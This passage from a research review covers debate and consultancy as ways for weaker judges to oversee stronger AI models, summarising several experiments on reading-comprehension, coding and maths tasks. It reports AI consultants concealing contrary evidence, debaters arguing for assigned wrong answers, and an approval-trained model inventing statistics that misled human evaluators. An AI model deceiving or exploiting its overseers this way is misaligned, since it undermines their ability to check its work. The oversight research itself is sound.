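In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Both correct and wrong consultants became less persuasive as the judge asked more questions, but the persuasiveness of wrong consultants fell more. In one published transcript, for example, a human judge had to decide why a man named Conners is upset with his subordinate, Bridges. The consultant, assigned the wrong answer, argued that a senator had scolded Conners over Bridges's attempt to get information, and quoted Conners complaining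 that Bridges had gotten a senator's secretary drunk. The judge asked for evidence of the scolding, and the consultant eventually admitted that the story did not describe one. The judge then chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

A consultant's evasions are easiest to expose when its answer makes a specific claim, as this one did. In the transcript about Haron Gorka's false name, the judge also asked good questions, but the consultant could answer them all without mentioning the passage that proved its answer wrong.

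### Where the errors came from

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories for all 161 wrong verdicts in the human study. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The team could give a verdict more than one label, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
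|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence from a wrong consultant | 74% | Does not apply |
| Correct side chose its quotations poorly | 13% | 67% |
| Correct debater did not answer the opponent's arguments | Does not apply | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the arguments or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Story only implied the correct answer | 4% | 14% |
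| Judge believed a wrong consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | Does not apply |

In most of the debates that judges got wrong, the story contained a line that clearly proved the correct answer or refuted the wrong one, but the honest debater did not use it. Honest debaters also often repeated an old quotation instead of finding a new one. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did, and that the models were far from optimal. If honest debaters had always chosen good quotations, the error rate could have fallen from 12% to about 4%. This is a best case, because some of those errors also had other causes.

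The analysis supports the prediction that judges will do better with stronger debaters. However, like the analysis by Michael and colleagues, it covers only wrong verdicts, so it misses cases where the debater arguing for the wrong answer overlooked a winning argument. Both debaters would benefit from searching the story more skillfully, and the error labels cannot show which would benefit more.

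The errors in consultancy are more troubling for stronger models, which would presumably be better at hiding evidence, as Michael and colleagues also expected. When a consultant offers no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

Better quotations would not fix every mistaken debate either. In about a quarter of them, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, often because a reader has to infer it from the whole story. More skill would help the honest debater least on these questions because there is no decisive line to quote, while a more persuasive opponent could still find lines that appear to support the wrong answer.

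## Tests on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge

The judge in a hidden-passage task lacks only the text. When Khan and colleagues gave their GPT-4-Turbo judge the whole story, it answered more than nine in ten questions correctly. People who supervise very capable AI systems will often have a different problem, because they may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Researchers have therefore also run debates in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. In these tests, debate has helped less reliably than in hidden-passage tasks, and persuasive debaters have improved judges' accuracy less.

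### Why a hidden passage favors debate

Without the passage, the judge is close to guessing, so almost any true information improves its accuracy. The quotation tool supplies information that the judge can trust without understanding it. A debate about a physics problem has no such tool, so both debaters can write plausible equations and the judge has to work out whose are wrong.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) pointed out that extra rounds had not made judges more accurate on QuALITY. Debaters may therefore gain little there from exposing each other's mistakes, which is supposed to be the main benefit of debate. Kenton and colleagues also doubted that people supervising superhuman systems would have anything like a quotation checker.

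### Early failures and a dispute over an abstract

Khan and colleagues settled on QuALITY after debate had failed on other tasks. They had GPT-4 argue for two possible answers to questions from ten public benchmarks and also judge the debates. On nine of the ten, the judge was less accurate after the debate than GPT-4 was when it answered directly using the best of several standard prompts. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions.

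GPT-4 already scored above 70% on these benchmarks, which left debate little room to help. The team therefore tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. The debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case, so they could not help the judge there either. A weaker judge, Claude 2, also did no better on MMLU, a broad exam of high-school and college subjects, after reading debates between GPT-4 debaters than it did alone.

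Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge that can see the whole problem may rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate. They also suspect that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments.

They reported these failures in an appendix. When they announced the study online, one reader called the abstract overstated because it claimed that debate consistently helps models and people without mentioning the narrow setting. The reader wanted the abstract to name QuALITY and say that the debaters knew more than the judges but were otherwise equally capable. The reader thought the team had found a case where debate works well, and that this was weaker evidence than choosing an interesting task and finding that debate works on it. The reader proposed physics questions as a more natural test, with a notably weaker model as the judge and its own attempt as the baseline.

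Another reader objected to the title, "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers", and would have preferred "Led" to "Leads". This reader argued that people working on AI governance might read only the title and conclude that researchers had shown that persuasion is good for truth in general. The first reader replied that titles have little room for such caveats and that avoiding overstatement matters more in abstracts.

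The team agreed that QuALITY was narrow and promised to revise the abstract. The published version begins the disputed sentence with "On the QuALITY comprehension task", but the title is unchanged. The team did not think the failures were strong evidence against debate, because they had spent only a few weeks on these tasks and had not trained any models. They proposed a harder test for the next generation of models, in which GPT-4 would judge debates between GPT-5 debaters on questions that GPT-5 answers much better than GPT-4 does. They said it would count against debate if GPT-4 still did no better than it did alone.

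### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much broader comparison later in 2024. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced every question to two possible answers. The judge could not see the passage in three of the tasks, which were QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

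Five tasks had no passage: MMLU, TruthfulQA, the ordinary version of GPQA, grade-school math problems whose candidate answers were computer programs, and PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. The ninth task used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater wrote four versions of every argument and used the one Gemini 1.5 Pro rated most persuasive.

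Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks, although the study is inconsistent about whether the difference on the image questions is statistically significant. Since the consultant was wrong half the time, comparing debate with the direct-answer baseline is a more demanding test.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, passage hidden | Debate against answering alone, no passage |
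|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard the two middle rows as the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit from the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no information it lacked. The two judges in the middle rows gained a little or nothing on the tasks without a passage. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so the image task had no weaker judge, and debate made no significant difference there (*p* = 0.11).

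Even where debate between two strong models helped most, every judge, including the weak ones, did better when it read the hidden passage itself.

The result did not depend much on how the team ran the debates. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and worked examples of judging did not significantly help them. Whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or in turn made no significant difference either. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to lower its accuracy or change nothing. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard the debaters' better reasoning. They also note that developers train models mostly to answer questions, so models may be unused to judging debates and could improve with further training.

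### Where the judge became the limit

The team also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen the wrong answer, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. A PrOntoQA puzzle lists facts and rules, such as that Fae is a cat, and asks whether a statement follows from them, such as that Fae is not herbivorous. The correct answer comes with a chain of reasoning, and the wrong answer has the same chain with some statements reversed. The judge has all the information it needs to find the error.

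In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical mistake. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this. Only one error came from the honest debater's poor arguments.

The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. The honest debater argued badly in two, and the judge was inattentive in two more. The judge made a logical error in one and needed outside information to settle another.

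Khan and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in their reading-comprehension debates, where most wrong verdicts resulted from poor quotations by the honest debater. Better debaters could fix that problem, but they would help much less when the judge cannot follow a correct objection. The two analyses also used different kinds of judges, with people judging the reading-comprehension debates. In addition, 24 transcripts from two tasks are a small sample.

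### When the model chooses the wrong answer

Open consultancy and open debate test a more ordinary failure, in which the strong model chooses a wrong answer and then defends it. For this test, Kenton and colleagues reused the transcripts in which a debater or consultant happened to argue for the answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly.

In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges sided with the protagonist less often. They were a little less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

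This difference does not show up in overall accuracy. On the tasks without a passage, the two protocols were about equally accurate, because the judges' large gains on the questions the model got wrong only offset their small losses on the more numerous questions it got right. On hidden-passage tasks, open consultancy was more accurate overall.

The questions the model gets wrong matter most for training, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the mistake. Open debate reduces this risk but does not remove it. The test covers only sincere errors, because the model was defending an answer it would have given anyway. It does not show how accurately judges would decide if the model knew the right answer and argued for another.

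### A weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy

Kenton and colleagues tested whether stronger debaters make judges more accurate outside QuALITY by holding a tournament with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 sampling. They sampled 512 pairings across the tasks and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge them.

Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, especially on the tasks without a passage. On the hidden-passage tasks, this advantage grew slightly with the debater's rating, and judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On the tasks without a passage, the advantage showed no clear trend, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and judge accuracy varied little. Kenton and colleagues describe the overall effect as weakly positive, and think the stronger trend Khan and colleagues found on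 QuALITY may not carry over reliably to other tasks.

Best-of-4 sampling raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. This would happen if the sampling helped the honest and dishonest sides about equally. Because best-of-N sampling approximates training with less compute, Kenton and colleagues consider the result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

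Several features of the tournament could have hidden a stronger trend:

- The debaters wrote only opening arguments, so nobody could refute anything. The theoretical case for debate depends on refutation.
- The judge was at least as capable as every debater. On the tasks without a passage, it could often have answered the question itself, whoever was arguing. With Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge the results were broadly similar, but that model was still stronger than Gemma 7B.
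- The sample was small. If the team spread the 512 debates evenly, each pair of debaters met about 51 times, compared with 582 debates per pair in the tournament of Khan and colleagues.
- The debater model chose among its own four arguments. Khan and colleagues used the judge model to choose among as many as 32, which fits the arguments much more closely to the judge's preferences.

The tournament is therefore good evidence that the trend on QuALITY is not universal, but only weak evidence that there is no trend when the judge is much less capable than the debaters.

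### When a critic helps

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested larger gaps in ability, using newer models. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge, who can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. Running hidden tests on the code or comparing the proposed grid with the answer shows whether the judge was right.

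The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic. The table gives gains in points of macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores on correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often the judge checked the solution itself, as a share of the reviewed transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked (consultancy / debate) |
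|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

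Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairings benefited, because the pairing in the top row had the smallest gap and still gained 14 points. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check.

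In the three pairings that gained, the critic was clearly a better classifier than the judge, and the judge kept checking solutions itself. In the other two, the critic and the judge classified about equally well. Those judges checked less once a critic was present, and instead summarized what the critic had said and treated it as testimony.

Where debate helped, it mostly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. This false positive rate was 7 to 10 points lower than with consultancy, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often. With a critic, these judges scored within three points of the critic. A better critic can therefore raise a judge to roughly the critic's level, after which more argument helps little.

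Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings that gained, the judge's verdict after reading only the critic's opening matched its verdict after reading the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. This agrees with the earlier finding that one round worked as well as three. Elasky and colleagues limit the claim to tests of verdicts. But in the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a reply to the critic did help a weakened judge.

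Debate's lead over consultancy also shrank, from 14 points to about 3, when the judge improved. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model used for the debaters, the score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score after debate stayed near 0.84.

### How far the condition explains the mixed results

Elasky and colleagues' condition fits most results from the earlier studies, although they do not claim to reconcile those studies, which assigned debaters to opposite sides and used other tasks and judges. On QuALITY, the debaters have read the story, and the judge can easily test what they say using checked quotations. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from copies of itself because they were no better informed. Gemma 7B had much more to learn but probably could not evaluate the arguments. In Khan and colleagues' GPQA debates, the debaters did not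 know the answers.

The experiments by Carro and colleagues, which also had no hidden passage, fit only partly. Carro and colleagues consider the ability gap between debaters and judges largest when the judges are people or small open models. People became more accurate after the debates, but model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. A large gap may therefore not be enough if the judge cannot weigh the arguments.

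If the condition holds in general, more skilled debaters should make a judge more accurate as long as they know more than the judge and the judge can still check their claims. The evidence is limited. Elasky and colleagues derived the condition, which they call a hypothesis, from the same five pairings it explains. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had no advantage and the judge also stopped checking, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

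The size of the gain also depends on the instructions to the judge. The original prompt for the programming problems told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to look for a concrete failing input. With this prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and overruled both debaters when they had correctly agreed. A simpler prompt raised its score after consultancy and cut debate's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points, but made the gpt-oss judge worse.

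No model in these experiments had to defend an answer it believed to be wrong. The critic could agree with the proposer, and most of its errors came from accepting wrong solutions, in which case the judge saw no objection. In a pilot on mathematics, the proposer wrongly gave 300 as the answer to a problem about handing out candy to 25 students, and the critic confirmed the arithmetic.

Errors in the answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In experiments published in February 2026 on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges endorsed 90% of solutions marked wrong after debates, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced much of this to faulty tasks and later found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates, so January 1 to 10 should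 give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that gave ten and the judge accepted it, so the judge was marked wrong.

### Letting the experts change their minds

If weak judges struggle to choose between two skilled debaters, another option is to let the debaters try to resolve the disagreement themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a version of debate in which each expert model has to keep defending its original answer. In the cooperative protocol, two expert models look for the specific point on which they disagree, examine the evidence, and may adopt each other's answer. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict.

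The test used 620 difficult questions on which two models had independently given different answers, one of them correct. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (a broader set of graduate-level questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions). The expert models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in one pairing, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking in the other. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma 3 4B.

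| Protocol | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Cooperative protocol | 62.1% |

Without the experts, the judge had to choose among all the options in a multiple-choice question, while the experts' answers narrowed the choice to two. A judge who picked one of those two at random would be right half the time, so the judge gained nothing from these debates beyond the two candidate answers. The judge did better with double consultancy, in which the judge read each expert's separate case, so the experts' replies to each other seem to have made the judge's task harder.

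The cooperative protocol beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, task and expert pairing. It led by an average of 21 points when the experts were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but by 4 points when they were GPT-4o and Claude, and double consultancy beat both protocols with that second pair. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges with the lowest unaided accuracy did 6.3 points better with the cooperative protocol, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from the conflict itself.

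The judge contributed very little to the cooperative result. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the protocol was about as accurate as the answers the experts agreed on. Trusting the stronger expert in each pairing would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the cooperative protocol. Varying the experts' persuasiveness had mixed effects and improved the protocol only slightly.

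Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally honest, and acknowledge that a dishonest one could undermine either protocol. In the cooperative version, a dishonest expert would only need to persuade the other expert, because the judge almost always accepts what the two agree on.

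## Training debaters and single advocates on reading-comprehension questions

Best-of-N sampling can only choose among arguments that a model already writes. If a model produces a certain kind of argument once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 will contain one about 0.16% of the time, so selection can make it at most 16 times as common. Training can exceed this limit because it makes rewarded arguments more likely, collects new arguments from the adjusted model, and repeats. A kind of argument that the original model almost never wrote can then become common. The model might learn a better way of finding evidence in a story, or just a phrase that the judge favors.

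Training is therefore a harder test of debate than selection. Two groups have trained debaters on QuALITY, and a third trained a single advocate on the same stories.

### Training the judge and the debaters together

Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the first of these experiments in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan therefore had two copies of Claude 2 write one argument each, without seeing the other's. Another version of Claude 2 read both arguments and chose an answer. The experiment used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing.

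The debaters trained by reinforcement learning, and each one's reward was the natural logarithm of the odds the judge gave its answer. If the judge gave answer A a probability of 80%, the odds were 4 to 1, so the debater arguing for A earned ln 4, or about 1.39, and the debater arguing for B lost the same amount. This part of the training doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

On a share of the training questions, the judge also learned to predict the correct answer from the two arguments. In initial runs without this step, the debaters picked up stylistic cues that the judge favored. For example, a debater would open its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the other answer looked right at first glance. Training the judge alongside the debaters removed the problem.

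As a control, Radhakrishnan trained a second judge on the same questions without showing it any arguments.

| Judge's training steps | Accuracy with arguments | Accuracy without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

In a talk the same year, Bowman said that the debaters had gained about 100 Elo points, judge accuracy had risen from 73% to 78%, and the system had become better at finding the truth even though the dishonest debater had improved. This summary is accurate but easy to misread. The 4.6-point rise in accuracy measures the effect of training the judge, not of improving the debaters. Each row of the table averages over all the debaters, from untrained to fully trained, and only the judge changes between rows.

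When Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' ratings instead, no version of the judge showed a strong trend. This explains why later descriptions of the experiment disagree. Arnesen and colleagues, looking only at the debaters, wrote that it had failed to show a significant increase in judge accuracy from training them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considered the debaters and the judge together and called the results promising.

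Radhakrishnan also found that judge accuracy depended heavily on the difference in rating between the honest and dishonest debaters. The fully trained judge handled unequal matches noticeably better than the untrained one, so training gave some protection against a dishonest debater stronger than its opponent, though Radhakrishnan saw clear room for improvement.

Even the strongest debater, which combined training with best-of-16 sampling, made serious mistakes. One question asked where Dan takes Blote in a flying machine. The correct answer is a prison. The argument for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, had three verified quotations, including one in which Dan looks up a company called "Time, Incorporated". The argument for the prison relied on a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and the machine passes through a barred door. The quotation tool marked this passage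 as unverified, which it does even for small copying errors, so the best evidence in the debate carried little weight.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues separated the two effects by training the judge first and then keeping it fixed. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies in earlier studies. About 10% of those verdicts were probably wrong. The judge's training data included none of the new debaters' arguments, so any later change in its accuracy had to come from the debaters.

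The debaters were copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, modified to read a whole story. Their training had several steps:

1. The model first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates, some by people and most by GPT-4-Turbo.
2. It then debated a copy of itself over two turns. On each turn, one side wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. One debate thus became four transcripts.
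3. The judge read all four. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side across the transcripts containing the speech.
4. This produced three pairs of competing speeches, one from the first turn and two from the second. The model learned from these pairs to prefer the higher-scoring speech, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step 1.
5. The team repeated steps 2 to 4 with the improved model, then trained again on all the pairs from both rounds. Each round supplied 7,512 pairs, drawn from 1,252 questions.

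Step 4 uses a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs. Ordinary DPO uses only which output was better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the judge's confidence was 80% after one speech and 70% after the other, the model was trained to favor the first with a probability of 67%. If the figures were 80% and 30%, the target probability was 97%. Pairs with similar scores therefore had less influence on what the model learned.

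On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters from step 1 (*p* < 10⁻⁶), although training had not rewarded the debaters for accuracy. Judge accuracy also rose on the questions where the step 1 model, when allowed to choose a side, picked the wrong answer. On those questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after debates and 56.7% after consultancies. These questions matter for oversight because the model's own answer would mislead a supervisor.

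The trained model won 82.5% of its matches against the model from step 1, but this win rate and the four-point gain in judge accuracy measure different things. The two models debated each question twice, swapping sides, and the winner was the model whose answers the judge had more confidence in on average. Suppose the judge gives the trained model's answer 95% when that answer is correct and 10% when it is wrong. The trained model wins with an average of 52.5%, although the judge chose the correct answer both times. A high win rate in this study therefore doesn't mean that the trained model often deceived the judge, and it can't be compared directly with the win rates reported by Khan and colleagues. It also doesn't show how accurate the judge would be if only the dishonest debater had been trained.

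### What the consultants learned

The team trained consultants with the same method and the same judge. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time before training and about 50% afterward. Judge accuracy showed no clear trend.

Accuracy averaged 68% across all versions of the consultant. If it stayed there throughout, the formula for consultancy (accuracy = 1/2 + *c* − *p*) implies that the judge became less suspicious of all consultants. Its acceptance of correct consultants rose from 54% to 68%, and its acceptance of wrong ones rose from 18% to 32%. At these win rates, the arithmetic ceiling on consultancy does not explain the flat accuracy.

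Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge in that study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Their judge had learned to expect a consultant to be wrong half the time, which made it harder to exploit. A better judge therefore seems to prevent the decline, but accuracy still doesn't rise as consultants become more persuasive.

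The variants of consultancy help show where debate's advantage comes from. These are averages over all stages of training:

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

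Hearing from both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between single consultancy and debate. The other two might come from the debaters' replies to each other, or from differences in training, because the consultants in every variant had trained alone to persuade a judge who heard only them, whereas the debaters had trained against an opponent.

Arnesen and colleagues tested this by training new models to give only one speech. Neither model can then reply to the other, so debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. Accuracy was the same for both at the start. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, although the difference from the final consultants was not significant. One-speech debates were also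 as accurate as two-speech debates. The remaining benefit therefore seems to come from training against an opponent. Replies seem to add little, and there was almost no sign in this experiment that refutation, which the original theory of debate relies on, influenced the judge.

After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before. The consultants' speeches contained 70% fewer, though this figure is noisy, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Only judges in debates can compare a well-supported case with a poorly supported one, because consultants argue alone.

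To check whether the models had merely learned the judge's tastes, the team had a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, evaluate the same transcripts. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, but the consultants' had a correlation of only 0.51. This means that the debaters' skills carried over to the second judge, while much of what the consultants had learned did not. Both judges were OpenAI models, however, so they may have shared some weaknesses.

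### Training one model for approval

Wen and colleagues trained a model that, unlike a consultant, chose its own answer to a QuALITY question and then argued for it, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. They started with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), taught it to imitate arguments from the human debate study by Michael and colleagues, and then trained it against one of two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

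The team then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to check the answers. They could consult the story for three minutes, though it takes about 15 minutes to read.

| Reward model | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts about QuALITY arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
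| Trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Under the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Most evaluators made more errors after training, 71% with the first reward model and 76% with the second. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not become careless.

Training made the model's mistakes harder for a hurried reader to catch. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to notice. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one argument about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

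Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in this experiment that affect how to read these figures, chiefly that the reward model never saw the story. When they reproduced the original setup, the trained model gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because it no longer chose between the answers, training could only improve the argument that followed. The model was right about half the time both before and after training, much like a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time.

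Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original study's lead researcher told them that withholding the story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen it either. They replied that those judges were given verified quotations and sometimes an opposing argument, while the reward model had neither. The human error rates are therefore good evidence of what happens when a model trains against a judge with so little information, but weak evidence about RLHF with a properly informed judge.

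Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for matching the answer key instead of for winning approval. Its answers became more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted wrong ones rose much less than with the approval-trained model. On the reading task, however, its explanations were unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

An opponent may provide the missing incentive. Reedi and colleagues evolved two sets of debate instructions, one selected for winning and the other for helping the judge reach the right answer. Only the second kind of selection requires an answer key. The instructions selected for winning did at least as well as the other set on new questions, and their drop in accuracy from practice questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller. The experiment changed only the instructions and used at most 100 practice questions, so it is weak evidence about what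 happens when training changes the model itself.

### What the effect sizes are worth

All three training experiments limited the judge's access to the text. In the two debate studies the judge saw only quotations, and in the study by Wen and colleagues the human judges had too little time to read the story. The experiments therefore test whether a debater or advocate reports a text honestly, which a checked quotation can often settle, and not whether the judge can follow reasoning beyond its ability. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was a much more capable model than the debaters but did not have the story.

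The four-point gain is also less certain than its *p*-value suggests. If each model had debated each of the 433 questions only once, a four-point difference would have a *p*-value of about 0.16. The published value is much smaller, presumably because it is based on many judgments on the same questions. Repeated judgments show that the difference is real for those questions and models, but not that a second training run would produce the same gain. It is somewhat reassuring that accuracy also rose with the skill of the one-speech debaters, which the team trained separately.

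Two rounds of training with an 8-billion-parameter model may fall well short of what a large developer could do, and such short training gives a model little time to discover a judge's weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues accept that stronger models might still learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments. The trend is encouraging over the range they tested, but it can't be extended far beyond it.

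Radhakrishnan had proposed a more demanding test, in which researchers would train a judge on tasks with known answers, stop training it, and then train debaters on a new kind of task to see whether the judge's verdicts stayed reliable. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to this test because their judge was fixed, but it had learned from debates about the same kind of stories. Kenton and colleagues later trained models on mathematics problems against a fixed judge that was weaker than the model in training.

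## Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

In the reading-comprehension experiments, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend and measured the judge's accuracy. That design cannot show whether training improves a model's own answers, because the model never chooses one. In 2026 several groups studied a different game, in which a proposer writes its own solution and a critic attacks it. The verdicts of a weaker judge, whose parameters never change, determine both players' rewards. The key result is proposer accuracy, the share of problems the proposer solves correctly.

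### What a developer would keep

In a post about their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training they would use only the proposer's first answer. The critic's turns and any later replies are there to make the reward accurate. They compare the critic to a defense lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may attack correct solutions, and even lie, as long as the proposer ends up giving correct answers.

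The judge doesn't have to become more accurate either. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied the same game without training any models, notes that the judge only has to favor correct solutions on average. If it accepts 60% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, it is right only 60% of the time. But a correct solution then earns an average reward of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, so the proposer gains by solving the problem. However, the judge may accept some kinds of wrong solution much more than 60% of the time, and the proposer would then earn more by producing those.

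Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on a language model's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to rely on it because programs cannot grade qualities such as good writing, and people cannot read AI agent transcripts that are millions of tokens long. They also expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, which would make the judge weaker than the model it supervises.

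### Gemini 2.5 Flash and its weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash against a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Flash Lite solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The Flash model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

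The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. If the critique is longer, the critic loses reward in proportion to the excess. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and gives eight independent verdicts. If six of them favor the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

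One model plays both roles. For each problem, the training program picks a turn at random and generates the earlier turns once. It then generates several versions of the chosen turn, continues the debate from each one to a verdict, and updates the model according to which versions earned more reward. About half of the training therefore teaches the model to solve problems and half to criticize. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable, so debate took longer to reach its best accuracy.

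Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. One, the baseline, had the judge read the solution without a critique. The other used the answer key to set the reward, which should give roughly the best result the model could reach.

### What the judge accepted without a critic

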